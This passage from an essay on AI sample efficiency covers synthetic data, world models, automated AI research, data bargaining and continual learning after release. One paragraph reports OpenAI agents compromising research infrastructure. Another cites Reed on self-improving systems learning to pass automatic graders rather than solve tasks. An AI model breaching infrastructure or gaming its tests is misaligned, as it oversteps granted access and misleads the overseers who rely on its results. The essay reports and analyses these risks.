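Each adjustment has to wait for the one before it, and small batches mean many adjustments. Min extrapolated the results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text. Training it would take about 214 epochs and 340 million adjustments, or 22.6 years on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. In a simulation, splitting the model across eight times as many chips made training 3.75 times as fast, which would cut the time to six years. Min offers these figures only as an illustration, since the largest model in the experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. They do show that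 assuming unlimited computation also means assuming unlimited time, which a company racing its competitors doesn't have.

### Writing new text from old

A developer can have a model rewrite a text instead of repeating it word for word. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*) again started from 200 million tokens of web text. They had a language model rephrase each document up to 32 times, then trained a new model on the originals and the rephrased versions. The new model did as well as one trained in the ordinary way on 1.48 times as much real text. That figure rose to 1.80 when they instead split each document and inserted an explanation of how each piece led to the next. These gains added to those from ensembles.

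The method relied indirectly on much more data, because Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new text, and Meta had trained that model on trillions of tokens. Some of its knowledge may have passed into the student model. Kim and colleagues think most of the benefit would remain if the model that wrote the text had learned from the same small collection as the student, but a model trained on so little text could not reliably follow instructions.

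Knoche describes a 2025 method, synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, that avoids most of this problem. Developers first find pairs of related documents in the training text. They then train a model to write the second document of each pair from the first, so the model has to learn what the two have in common. Finally, that model writes new documents for the whole collection, and the developers mix these into the training text. The method does use an outside model to find the pairs.

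The researchers tested the method on models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. They compared it with repeating the text and with training on 20 times as much unique text. The synthetic documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that the extra real text gave. If every doubling of the data brought the same improvement, that would match the gain from about six times as much unique text, not 12 times.

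Training need not start with text, as the experiments with moving grid patterns showed. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats heavy weight decay, ensembles and this kind of non-text training as competing ways to use computation once natural text has run out.

### Practice inside a learned simulator

A system can practise skills that involve acting inside a world model, which is a simulator it learns from data. Dreamer 4, which Knoche discusses, learned to play the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, a little over a year of full-time work. It used the recordings to build a simulator that predicts what the screen will show after each action, then improved its play by trial and reward inside the simulator. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of correct steps, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it without playing the real game during training.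 Earlier systems that learned from recordings did much worse with 100 times as much data.

Recordings that include the player's keystrokes are harder to get than plain video, but Dreamer 4 needed few of them. Its simulator learned most of what it needed about the effects of actions with keystrokes for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video. Developers might therefore be able to use ordinary video to train a system on how the world behaves, and a much smaller set of recordings labelled with actions to train it to act.

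EfficientZero V2 learns by playing. It uses its world model to look ahead before each move, and it revisits old experience with its improved model to learn more from it. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was 2.43 and its median 1.29, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a standard human score. Its researchers therefore described its performance as superhuman.

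Results vary widely between games, and a few very high scores raise the average. EfficientZero V2 fell below the human score on 11 of the 26 games.

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program did best in games that call for fast reactions and reward them immediately. It did worst in games where a player has to explore a large space or complete a long series of steps before scoring. People already know what a maze or a clue is for, whereas the program had to learn this by chance, and a world model cannot simulate a reward that the program has never encountered.

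Byrnes objects, as he did about AlphaZero, that imagined practice is still practice. He adds that a person replaying a chess game in their head takes in little else, so the replay takes the place of new experience, whereas a machine can add millions of imagined hours to its real ones. He considers repeated passes over the same data equally irrelevant when comparing brains with machines.

A commenter suggested that people might unconsciously simulate events much faster than real time, which would make the brain more like Dreamer. Byrnes finds this implausible. Whether or not he is right, developers would gain just as much from simulated experience, because his objection is about how people and machines compare. If a robot could learn a task from ten real hours and a million imagined ones, its makers would have solved their data problem, even if it remained a far less efficient learner than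 a person.

So far, world models this good exist only for limited settings such as games. Developers of language models have also had little reason to build them, because running the code in a programming task gives a perfectly accurate result and takes less computation than simulating it. A learned simulator would be most valuable for work in which real attempts are slow or expensive, but such work also provides the least experience for training one.

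### Better learning or better data

Although researchers know many ways to save data, Patel, as noted earlier, attributes the improvement in frontier models to better data rather than greater sample efficiency. In *More learning, less data*, the machine learning researcher Albert Gu calls it an open secret that most of the work on these models goes into the data rather than the design of the network. He sees this as a symptom of inefficient learning, since people have to prepare the material before a model can use it.

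The usual measurements of algorithmic progress can't show whether models need less data than before, because they count computation. The estimates that Byrnes collected would look the same if models still needed just as much text. For instance, many recent models use only a small part of their network for each token, which saves a great deal of computation without reducing the number of tokens needed.

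In a debate about those estimates, one of Byrnes's critics compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the most sensible ending for a short description. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, used about a tenth as much computation as two families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to reach the same scores. The critic found no innovation in DeepMind's paper that obviously explained the difference, and said only that the other two teams were behind where DeepMind had been in 2021.

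Byrnes replied that the data could explain it. Gopher's training collection contained 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the collection used for the other two, and 2.7 terabytes of news. The older model also performed better, which is hard to explain by steady progress in published methods. But the families differ in both data and training, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

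The critic also objected that MIT FutureTech's study of past gains tested only six innovations, while by the critic's count the field has produced more than 40. The study omitted Muon, for example, a newer procedure for adjusting a network's parameters that the critic says roughly halves the computation needed. For a model of the same size, half the computation means half the tokens, so Muon would improve sample efficiency. One of the MIT researchers replied that the study covered only 2012 to early 2023, before such methods were in use.

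The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that keep the text fixed and change only the method. Kim and colleagues did this, as did Min, and both got clearly better models from the same text, so learning methods can improve without any change in the data. But the improvements were small multiples and came from academic experiments with small models, so we can't infer from them what changed inside the large companies.

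Whether better data counts as better sample efficiency also depends partly on the definition. If a developer discards the worst half of its text and the resulting model scores just as well, sample efficiency has doubled by Dorner's formula, although the learner hasn't changed. This kind of gain requires having text to discard, so it helps with web pages and computer code but hardly at all in a field with only a few hundred documents, where repetition, weight decay and ensembles are more useful.

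The known savings are far too small to close the total gap. If the best extrapolated savings from ensembles (5.17 times) and synthetic text (1.80 times) combined perfectly, models would need about nine times less data. The lowest ratio between a frontier training set and the words a person receives was 25,000, so a gap of almost 2,800 times would remain. Breadth of knowledge accounts for part of that, as does whatever people inherit or learn from their senses, but the ways of using more computation that researchers have tested do not account for the rest.

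### Gwern's proposal for very large networks

Researchers have not tested every way of using computation, and Gwern proposes one very different from current practice. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* starts from the observation that the brain is enormous compared with the data it receives. Knoche makes the same point. Evolution could enlarge the brain if the body supplied more energy, but it could not lengthen childhood indefinitely. Byrnes considers this a coherent explanation of human efficiency but rejects it because the brain also differs from a language model in its wiring and its ability to keep learning.

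Gwern suggests that today's models settle too early on solutions that rely on memorised details and shortcuts. A much larger network, trained on a small, varied collection of text, might avoid this if developers repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Large adjustments would "catapult" the network out of a memorising solution, and small ones would let it settle into a better one. Gwern expects such a network to forget many facts, as people do, but to understand more from less data.

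The main precedent is an effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on simple arithmetic problems, and it soon memorised the answers to those problems but failed on new ones. After much more training, it began to solve the new problems too, because it had found a general method. Strong weight decay made this more likely. Nobody knows whether anything similar would happen with ordinary language, which has no single correct method to discover.

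The results on fixed data give the proposal some indirect support. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, networks far larger than usual for their data kept improving once weight decay was strong enough. In Min's experiments, noisier adjustments helped. But Kim and colleagues' largest single model had 1.4 billion parameters, and Gwern suggests that the effect might appear only at 10 trillion parameters or even 100 trillion.

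Computing cost need not be the obstacle to trying it. One pass over 100 million words, or about 133 million tokens, with 100 trillion parameters would take:

6 × 10^14 × 1.33 × 10^8 ≈ 8 × 10^22 operations

OpenAI could have made about 250 such passes with the computation it used to train GPT-4. Holding the network in memory would be harder, since the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Training would also involve many steps that have to run one after another, and researchers would probably need many attempts to find settings that worked.

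Gwern calls the proposal speculative and says there is essentially no research on training language models of this size, or on raising and lowering the learning rate in this way for large ones. Gwern also expects the network to look unimpressive until late in training, so a failed attempt would be hard to interpret. Supporters of the proposal could always say that the researchers stopped too soon or built too small a network.

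Gwern therefore suggests starting with arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, those that current models get wrong, and train small models with and without catapulting. They would then check whether the catapulted models improve faster as training grows, which would change the exponent of their scaling law. A better score at one size would not be enough. If the exponent did change, the limits that Patel and others calculate from the present exponents would no longer apply. If careful experiments found no change in arithmetic, where a general method certainly exists, there would be little reason to expect a change in language.

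## Whether data-hungry AI can automate AI research and master new fields

Agents at AI companies already write code for experiments and monitor training runs. If they can also find a way for models to learn from much less data, forecasts that treat today's need for data as a lasting limit will be wrong.

People who agree that models learn poorly disagree about risk partly because they disagree about whether such models can automate AI research. Bouchard thinks they cannot. Byrnes expects a better learning method to come mainly from people, and Patel left the question for a later essay. Forethought concluded in September 2026 that data shortages would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. Four months earlier, Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is good at everything else.

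### Three kinds of data shortage

Forethought distinguishes three things that developers may lack.

| Shortage | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data of a kind developers already have | Further programming exercises of the same difficulty |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills the data already covers | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems |
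| Coverage | Data on skills that are absent from the collection | The steps in building a financial model, when developers have only finished models |

These shortages could matter before AI matches people at AI research, during the software intelligence explosion that might follow, and afterwards, as AI learns the other jobs in the economy. Forethought's estimate of a minor slowdown covers only the explosion. Forethought thinks shortages might "significantly" delay the point at which AI matches human researchers. AI has plenty of code to learn from, but few records of how good researchers decide which experiments to run. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

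AI companies are unusually well placed to do this because the work happens on their own computers, so they can see where an agent fails and write training material for that failure. Reed makes the same exception to his own argument, noting that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for programming.

### How much AI research agents do now

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often its agents succeed without help. The table also includes a figure for Anthropic from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

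| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tasks of two to four human hours that agents finished alone | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| OpenAI tasks of four to eight human hours that agents finished alone | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better choices of task could explain some of the rise. Anthropic's figure depends partly on Claude's own ratings, and "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised.

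Success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since code for a company's newest model has to suit a design that nobody has described in public. The coding tasks may also have been harder.

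Agents contribute least to the choice of what to work on. In OpenAI's September analysis, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. In November, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' judgment. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

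More activity doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, so METR tried to measure progress directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

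METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

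By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported in October no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's own progress. But on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported an interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if AI makes design and debugging easier while something else, such as computing power, limits the pace of progress. The situation may also have changed between the two statements.

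This evidence makes it hard to defend Bouchard's claim that inefficient learners can't do AI research, at least for well-specified parts of the job. But none of these figures measures sample efficiency. Benchmark scores would rise just as fast if the agents were instead helping developers collect better data and build more practice tasks. The remark about pretraining insights is the closest thing here to evidence that agents are improving how models learn, and it comes from interviews.

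### Why shortages might slow an explosion without stopping it

Forethought considers an explosion to start when an AI company would make about as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. Because people and AI are good at different things, the two together might then contribute ten times as much as people alone. Even METR's upper estimates for Anthropic are well short of that starting point.

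Forethought expects that AI would still learn inefficiently at that point. It would match people because it had trained on millions of posts about today's techniques and billions of lines of code, and had practised on tasks that developers built up over years. Each important invention makes some of this material less useful. Models can work well with the transformer because their training data includes countless tutorials, questions and programs that cover it. The paper that introduced it would not have been enough. When AI invents something equally important, no such collection will exist, so AI might match people at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using the ones it invents.

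Forethought calls the resulting burden a "paradigm tax". AI could handle it by generating many varied examples for each new technique, although models often learn less from AI-generated text than from human writing. Developers could also improve in-context learning so that a model can use a technique after reading about it once.

The evidence on prompts suggests that the second route partly works. GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games in about as few actions as people did, and GPT-5.2 learned chess openings from notes. But models given a grammar book got nearly all their benefit from its examples and little from its explanations, and research papers consist largely of explanation.

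A second difficulty is data quality. Developers currently improve their data by discarding bad text and drawing on human expertise. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software into practice tasks. These methods can make data about as good as the best people's work. To go further, AI must produce better demonstrations than any it has seen, for example by working on a problem for a long time and then training a new model to reach the same answer quickly. Forethought thinks this will work, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. But it will take more computation than copying what experts already know.

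Neither delay prevents acceleration if it is about the same at every stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a data shortage the first advance takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The table shows how many months each advance would take in that case, with a constant delay, and with a growing delay.

| Advance | No shortage | Always 50% longer | 1.5, 3, 6, then 12 times as long |
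|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Second | 6 | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 3 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 2.25 | 18 |

With a constant delay factor, each advance still takes half as long as the one before, but if the factor doubles every time, there is no acceleration. Forethought expects the delays to be minor and would be surprised if they made the explosion take more than twice as long, but this is a judgment rather than a calculation.

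The delay might well grow, because later techniques would build on earlier ones that AI had also invented, so each would be further from anything people had written about. Forethought answers that developers would face most of the delay only once, because after they had found a way to teach models entirely new ideas, they could use it for every later invention. This is plausible, but it assumes that developers would succeed early at getting models to learn a new subject deeply from very little material, which models do badly today.

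Forethought worries least about the quantity of data, because progress in software means getting the same capabilities from less computation and less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. But it concedes that some improvements work better in larger training runs, so progress might be only half as fast if the size of those runs stayed fixed. That would halve r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of total research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. An estimate of 1.5, for example, would fall to 0.75, and there would be no explosion.

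Forethought counts this as a shortage of computation, not data. It deserves more weight than either of the other drawbacks, because MIT FutureTech attributed most of the past decade's efficiency gains to innovations that save more computation in larger training runs.

Automated researchers can measure whether an idea improves sample efficiency, so nobody has to judge whether the idea is profound. An agent can train two small models on the same text and see which predicts new text better, as Kim and colleagues did with ensembles and weight decay. But a method that works better with a billion parameters may not work better with a trillion, and finding out requires a much larger training run. A shortage of computing power could therefore slow the search even if the agents had plenty of ideas.

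### Fields that leave no record

Reed is willing to suppose that AI companies automate their own research, but he denies that the resulting systems could soon run a large company, cure Alzheimer's disease or design better military drones. In his view, nobody gets good at most things without practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise.

Reed's evidence is that models' abilities are uneven. They could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to practising law. Mechanize says each of its practice environments takes one engineer a week to build and is meant to correct one observed failure. Reed argues that if reinforcement learning produced broad ability, companies would not need to fix failures one at a time, and they would have shown convincing evidence of that ability by now.

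Even a thousandfold gain in sample efficiency doesn't help a model if it has no relevant data to learn from. For most tasks, Reed says, the available text contains advice and commentary but no record of the steps someone took. Programming is the main exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself. He asks how good models would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and argues that most other occupations are in that position. Training a model on what people have written about negotiation is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

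AI could try to create the missing experience in simulations, but Reed doubts that it could measure whether it was improving. He reports that on SWE-bench, a test in which models fix problems in real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. An isolated system that used such tests to improve itself might mostly get better at passing them. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to the rule that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

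Reed's other reason, which he calls more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. People reveal what they want through what they do, so information about how millions of customers will respond to a new product does not exist until someone offers it to them. No simulator can provide that information beforehand, however intelligent its designer. He compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and by about the fifth minute his plan has almost nothing to do with what the other players are doing.

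### Taking a learning method into a new field

Forethought's analysis contains an answer to Reed, though it doesn't name him. It distinguishes a trained network from the method used to train it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method can train networks to master either game. Engineers designed the transformer for text, then found it also worked for images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved among hunters on the savannah, yet people use it for string theory. So a system could be deployed knowing nothing about negotiation and still learn it quickly.

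Developers could also test a method for this before relying on it. Forethought suggests that they develop it on programming and mathematics, then see how well it works for learning an online multiplayer game, specialised accounting software, a government computer system and a few real-world tasks. Human learning transferred to tasks this far from everyday life even though evolution never tested brains on them.

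Reed anticipated this reply. He doubts that researchers confined to a data centre could judge which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test it on, like the one evolution had.

Forethought's examples show that a method can work in several fields, but not that it learns equally efficiently in all of them. AlphaZero needed an enormous number of practice games for each game it learned. EfficientZero V2 used the same learning method for all its Atari games and was far better than people at some and far worse at others. Similarly, a method that developers had tuned on programming problems could need few examples for accounting and far too many for diplomacy. The human brain is the only precedent for learning efficiently across very different fields, and it evolved among real allies and opponents.

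Reed's point about zero data would also apply to people. A new diplomat has no archive of step-by-step negotiations to practise on either, but can become competent with general knowledge, some advice from colleagues and a few early attempts. Four months after Reed's essay, GPT-6 Astra did something similar in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games give immediate feedback on every move, while a negotiation may take months and the negotiator may never learn what the other side would have accepted. The result weakens Reed's argument about work with quick feedback but leaves it largely intact for other work.

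### A thousand workers for four months

To gather the missing data, Forethought proposes that 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months. This would capture about 300 years of work per job. Someone who learned the job in five years would have needed less than 2% of that.

Whether 300 years of recordings is enough depends on how efficiently the AI learns. At 40 hours a week for 17 weeks, the recordings would total about 680,000 hours. Robot developers already have millions of hours of demonstrations, and their machines still can't do open-ended work. Tesla's 10 billion miles, at 30 miles per hour, would take nearly 500 times as long as the recordings. The proposal therefore helps only if AI researchers, human or automated, have already found a much better learning method, as Forethought assumes they will have by then.

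Recordings also have gaps that adding more workers would not fill. Four months of recording cannot cover a two-year construction project from start to finish. The cameras show what experienced people did, but seldom what would have happened if they had done something else, which a learner needs to know when it makes its own mistakes. Forethought accepts that for roles only one person holds, AI would have to shadow that person as an apprentice does.

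Reed mentions that AI companies could build factories and equip the workers with cameras, but he says progress would then depend on how fast a company could involve itself in the real economy, which would be very expensive. The wages alone may not be prohibitive. At an assumed $50,000 a year each, 1,000 people would cost about $17 million for four months, and hiring that many for each of 1,000 different jobs would cost about $17 billion. The largest AI companies could afford that, so permission to film in other people's workplaces may be harder to get than the money.

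Forethought and Reed both accept that AI will need real-world data for most jobs and that companies can collect it. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion, while Reed expects a long series of deployments, each in a different industry. Forethought's estimate seems reasonable for jobs that many people do in similar ways and that give quick results. Reed has the better argument for work in which outcomes take years or opponents adapt.

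### Where data is plentiful and where it is missing

AI can become dangerous in fields with plentiful data without a breakthrough. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI also reports that in July it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it temporarily shut down a service it used for training.

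These events matter for Reed's suggestion that policymakers may be wrong to focus on how companies use AI internally. He reasons that a system would need wide deployment to become superintelligent in every field. But a system needs only skill at programming and hacking to cause serious trouble inside a company, and data is easiest to get for those skills.

A shortage of data gives some protection, but a learning method that needs less data would remove that protection. It would also remove obstacles to useful work. Tucker and colleagues expect greater data efficiency to help most where each example is expensive, as with medical tests, laboratory experiments and robots, or where no more examples can be produced, as with ancient languages.

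For misuse, they argue that the outcome depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in a field, how quickly defenders adopt new tools, and which side improves faster as learning becomes more efficient. Software that finds security flaws can help an attacker break in or a developer fix the flaws before release. Defenders often start with more data. For example, a bank may have years of records of attempted fraud that a new fraudster lacks. A method that learns from a handful of cases would reduce the bank's advantage, but it would also help a small charity that has never kept such records.

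Greater data efficiency also has mixed effects on competition. Tucker and colleagues think that more companies could offer a given service if everyone needed less data, but that large companies may gain more. If a better model raises customers' use of a product by 5%, the company with the most customers earns the most from it. And in a market where the best product takes nearly all the sales, the same company would still lead if every company became more efficient.

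Small improvements can also be worth a great deal to a company whose system is already good. If a system does each task correctly with probability p, the expected number of successes before its first error is:

p / (1 − p)

A system that is 99% reliable completes an average of 99 tasks for each one it fails, and one that is 99.9% reliable completes 999. This improvement of less than one percentage point makes errors ten times rarer, which might be enough to let the system work unattended.

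Tucker and colleagues assume that all companies have access to the same algorithms. But in a software intelligence explosion, one company might find a far better learning method, keep it secret, and overtake competitors that have more data.

### The bargaining power of those who hold data

Reed thinks organisations with detailed records of real work have far more power than they realise. He cites Ukraine, which already uses its data as leverage, and suggests Europe could do the same with its long record of science and industry. Such data is also many companies' main advantage over rivals. Forethought notes that AI companies now win business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

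Forethought nevertheless expects most data holders to make a deal. An AI company that can use the data across the whole economy could pay a holder more than the holder would earn from the data, perhaps in the AI company's shares. Alternatively, it could train a separate model only for the company that supplied the data, which would preserve that company's advantage. Some owners may still refuse because they want to keep running their business or hold out for a better price, and employees may resist helping to train their replacements. Forethought thinks refusal would be hard to sustain once a competitor had adopted AI.

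How much a data holder can charge depends partly on how efficiently the AI learns. Tucker and colleagues write f(d) for the performance a system reaches with d examples, and model higher efficiency in two ways. It may have the same effect as adding c examples, f(d + c), or as multiplying the number of examples by a, f(a × d). They say that higher efficiency makes one further example less valuable in the first case and more valuable in the second.

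The second result depends on the shape of the curve. The value of one further example is a × f′(a × d), where f′ is the slope of f, and that slope gets smaller as a × d grows. In the Chinchilla law, the loss due to limited data is B/D^β. If each token counts as a tokens, one further token reduces the loss by a^(−β) times as much as before. With the corrected β of 0.3658 and a tenfold gain in efficiency, that is:

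10^(−0.3658) ≈ 0.43

By this law, an extra token would be worth less than half as much to a developer who already has a large collection. A better method can instead make a small collection more valuable. If a clinic has 200 records of a rare disease and a system needs 1,000 to learn anything useful, the records are worth little, but they become valuable if a better method needs only 100.

Data holders' bargaining power also depends on how many others could sell similar data. If a model needs records from most of a country's hospitals, a few that refuse can delay the project, but if it needs records from only one, the hospitals compete to sell and the price falls. Ukraine would keep more of its bargaining power, because few others have comparable data from a current war. Many data holders therefore probably have the most bargaining power now, while AI still learns inefficiently.

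AI companies could avoid the negotiation. Reed suggests that they may take over whole lines of business and collect the data by running them. The existing companies would then lose their market as well as the chance to sell their data.

### Systems that keep learning after release

Developers who test a model before release assume that customers will use roughly the same system. That assumption is fairly good today, because a model's parameters stay fixed and teaching it a difficult new skill usually takes a training run. If a test shows that a model can't help someone make a weapon, the result is still informative months later, unless somebody retrains the model or gives it better tools.

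If a system learned as efficiently as a person and kept learning on the job, such results would go out of date. It could fail a test of laboratory skills in January and acquire those skills by March from a manual and some practice. If a million copies learned separately in different workplaces, they would gradually become a million different systems, and the developer would have tested none of them in its current form. If the copies pooled what they learned, one bad lesson could reach all of them at once. A mild form of the problem already exists, since agents can keep notes from one session to the next.

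Efficient learning could weaken testing even for systems that stop learning at release. Tucker and colleagues point out that developers usually evaluate a model with the data they have, and that a large collection is more likely to contain unusual cases. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10,000 cases, a collection of a million contains about 100 examples, while a collection of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of containing any. A developer who needed just 1,000 examples to train a good system might therefore release it without seeing how it behaves in that situation. Tucker and colleagues recommend adding rare cases to the tests.

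Developers would also have to repeat the tests after release for systems that keep learning. They could let a system learn freely within one job but require a new evaluation before it applied what it had learned to another. They could save each earlier version, so that they could undo harmful changes and compare how the old and new versions behave on the same tests. Each of these measures reduces the commercial benefit of a system that adapts immediately, so competing companies would be tempted to skip them.

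Better sample efficiency would also make some safety methods cheaper. Human feedback is among the most expensive kinds of data, and Tucker and colleagues expect methods that rely on it to become more practical as systems need less of it. Experts could spend an hour on a difficult case instead of a minute, and a system might learn more from a few hundred of these careful judgments than it now does from many thousands of hurried ones.
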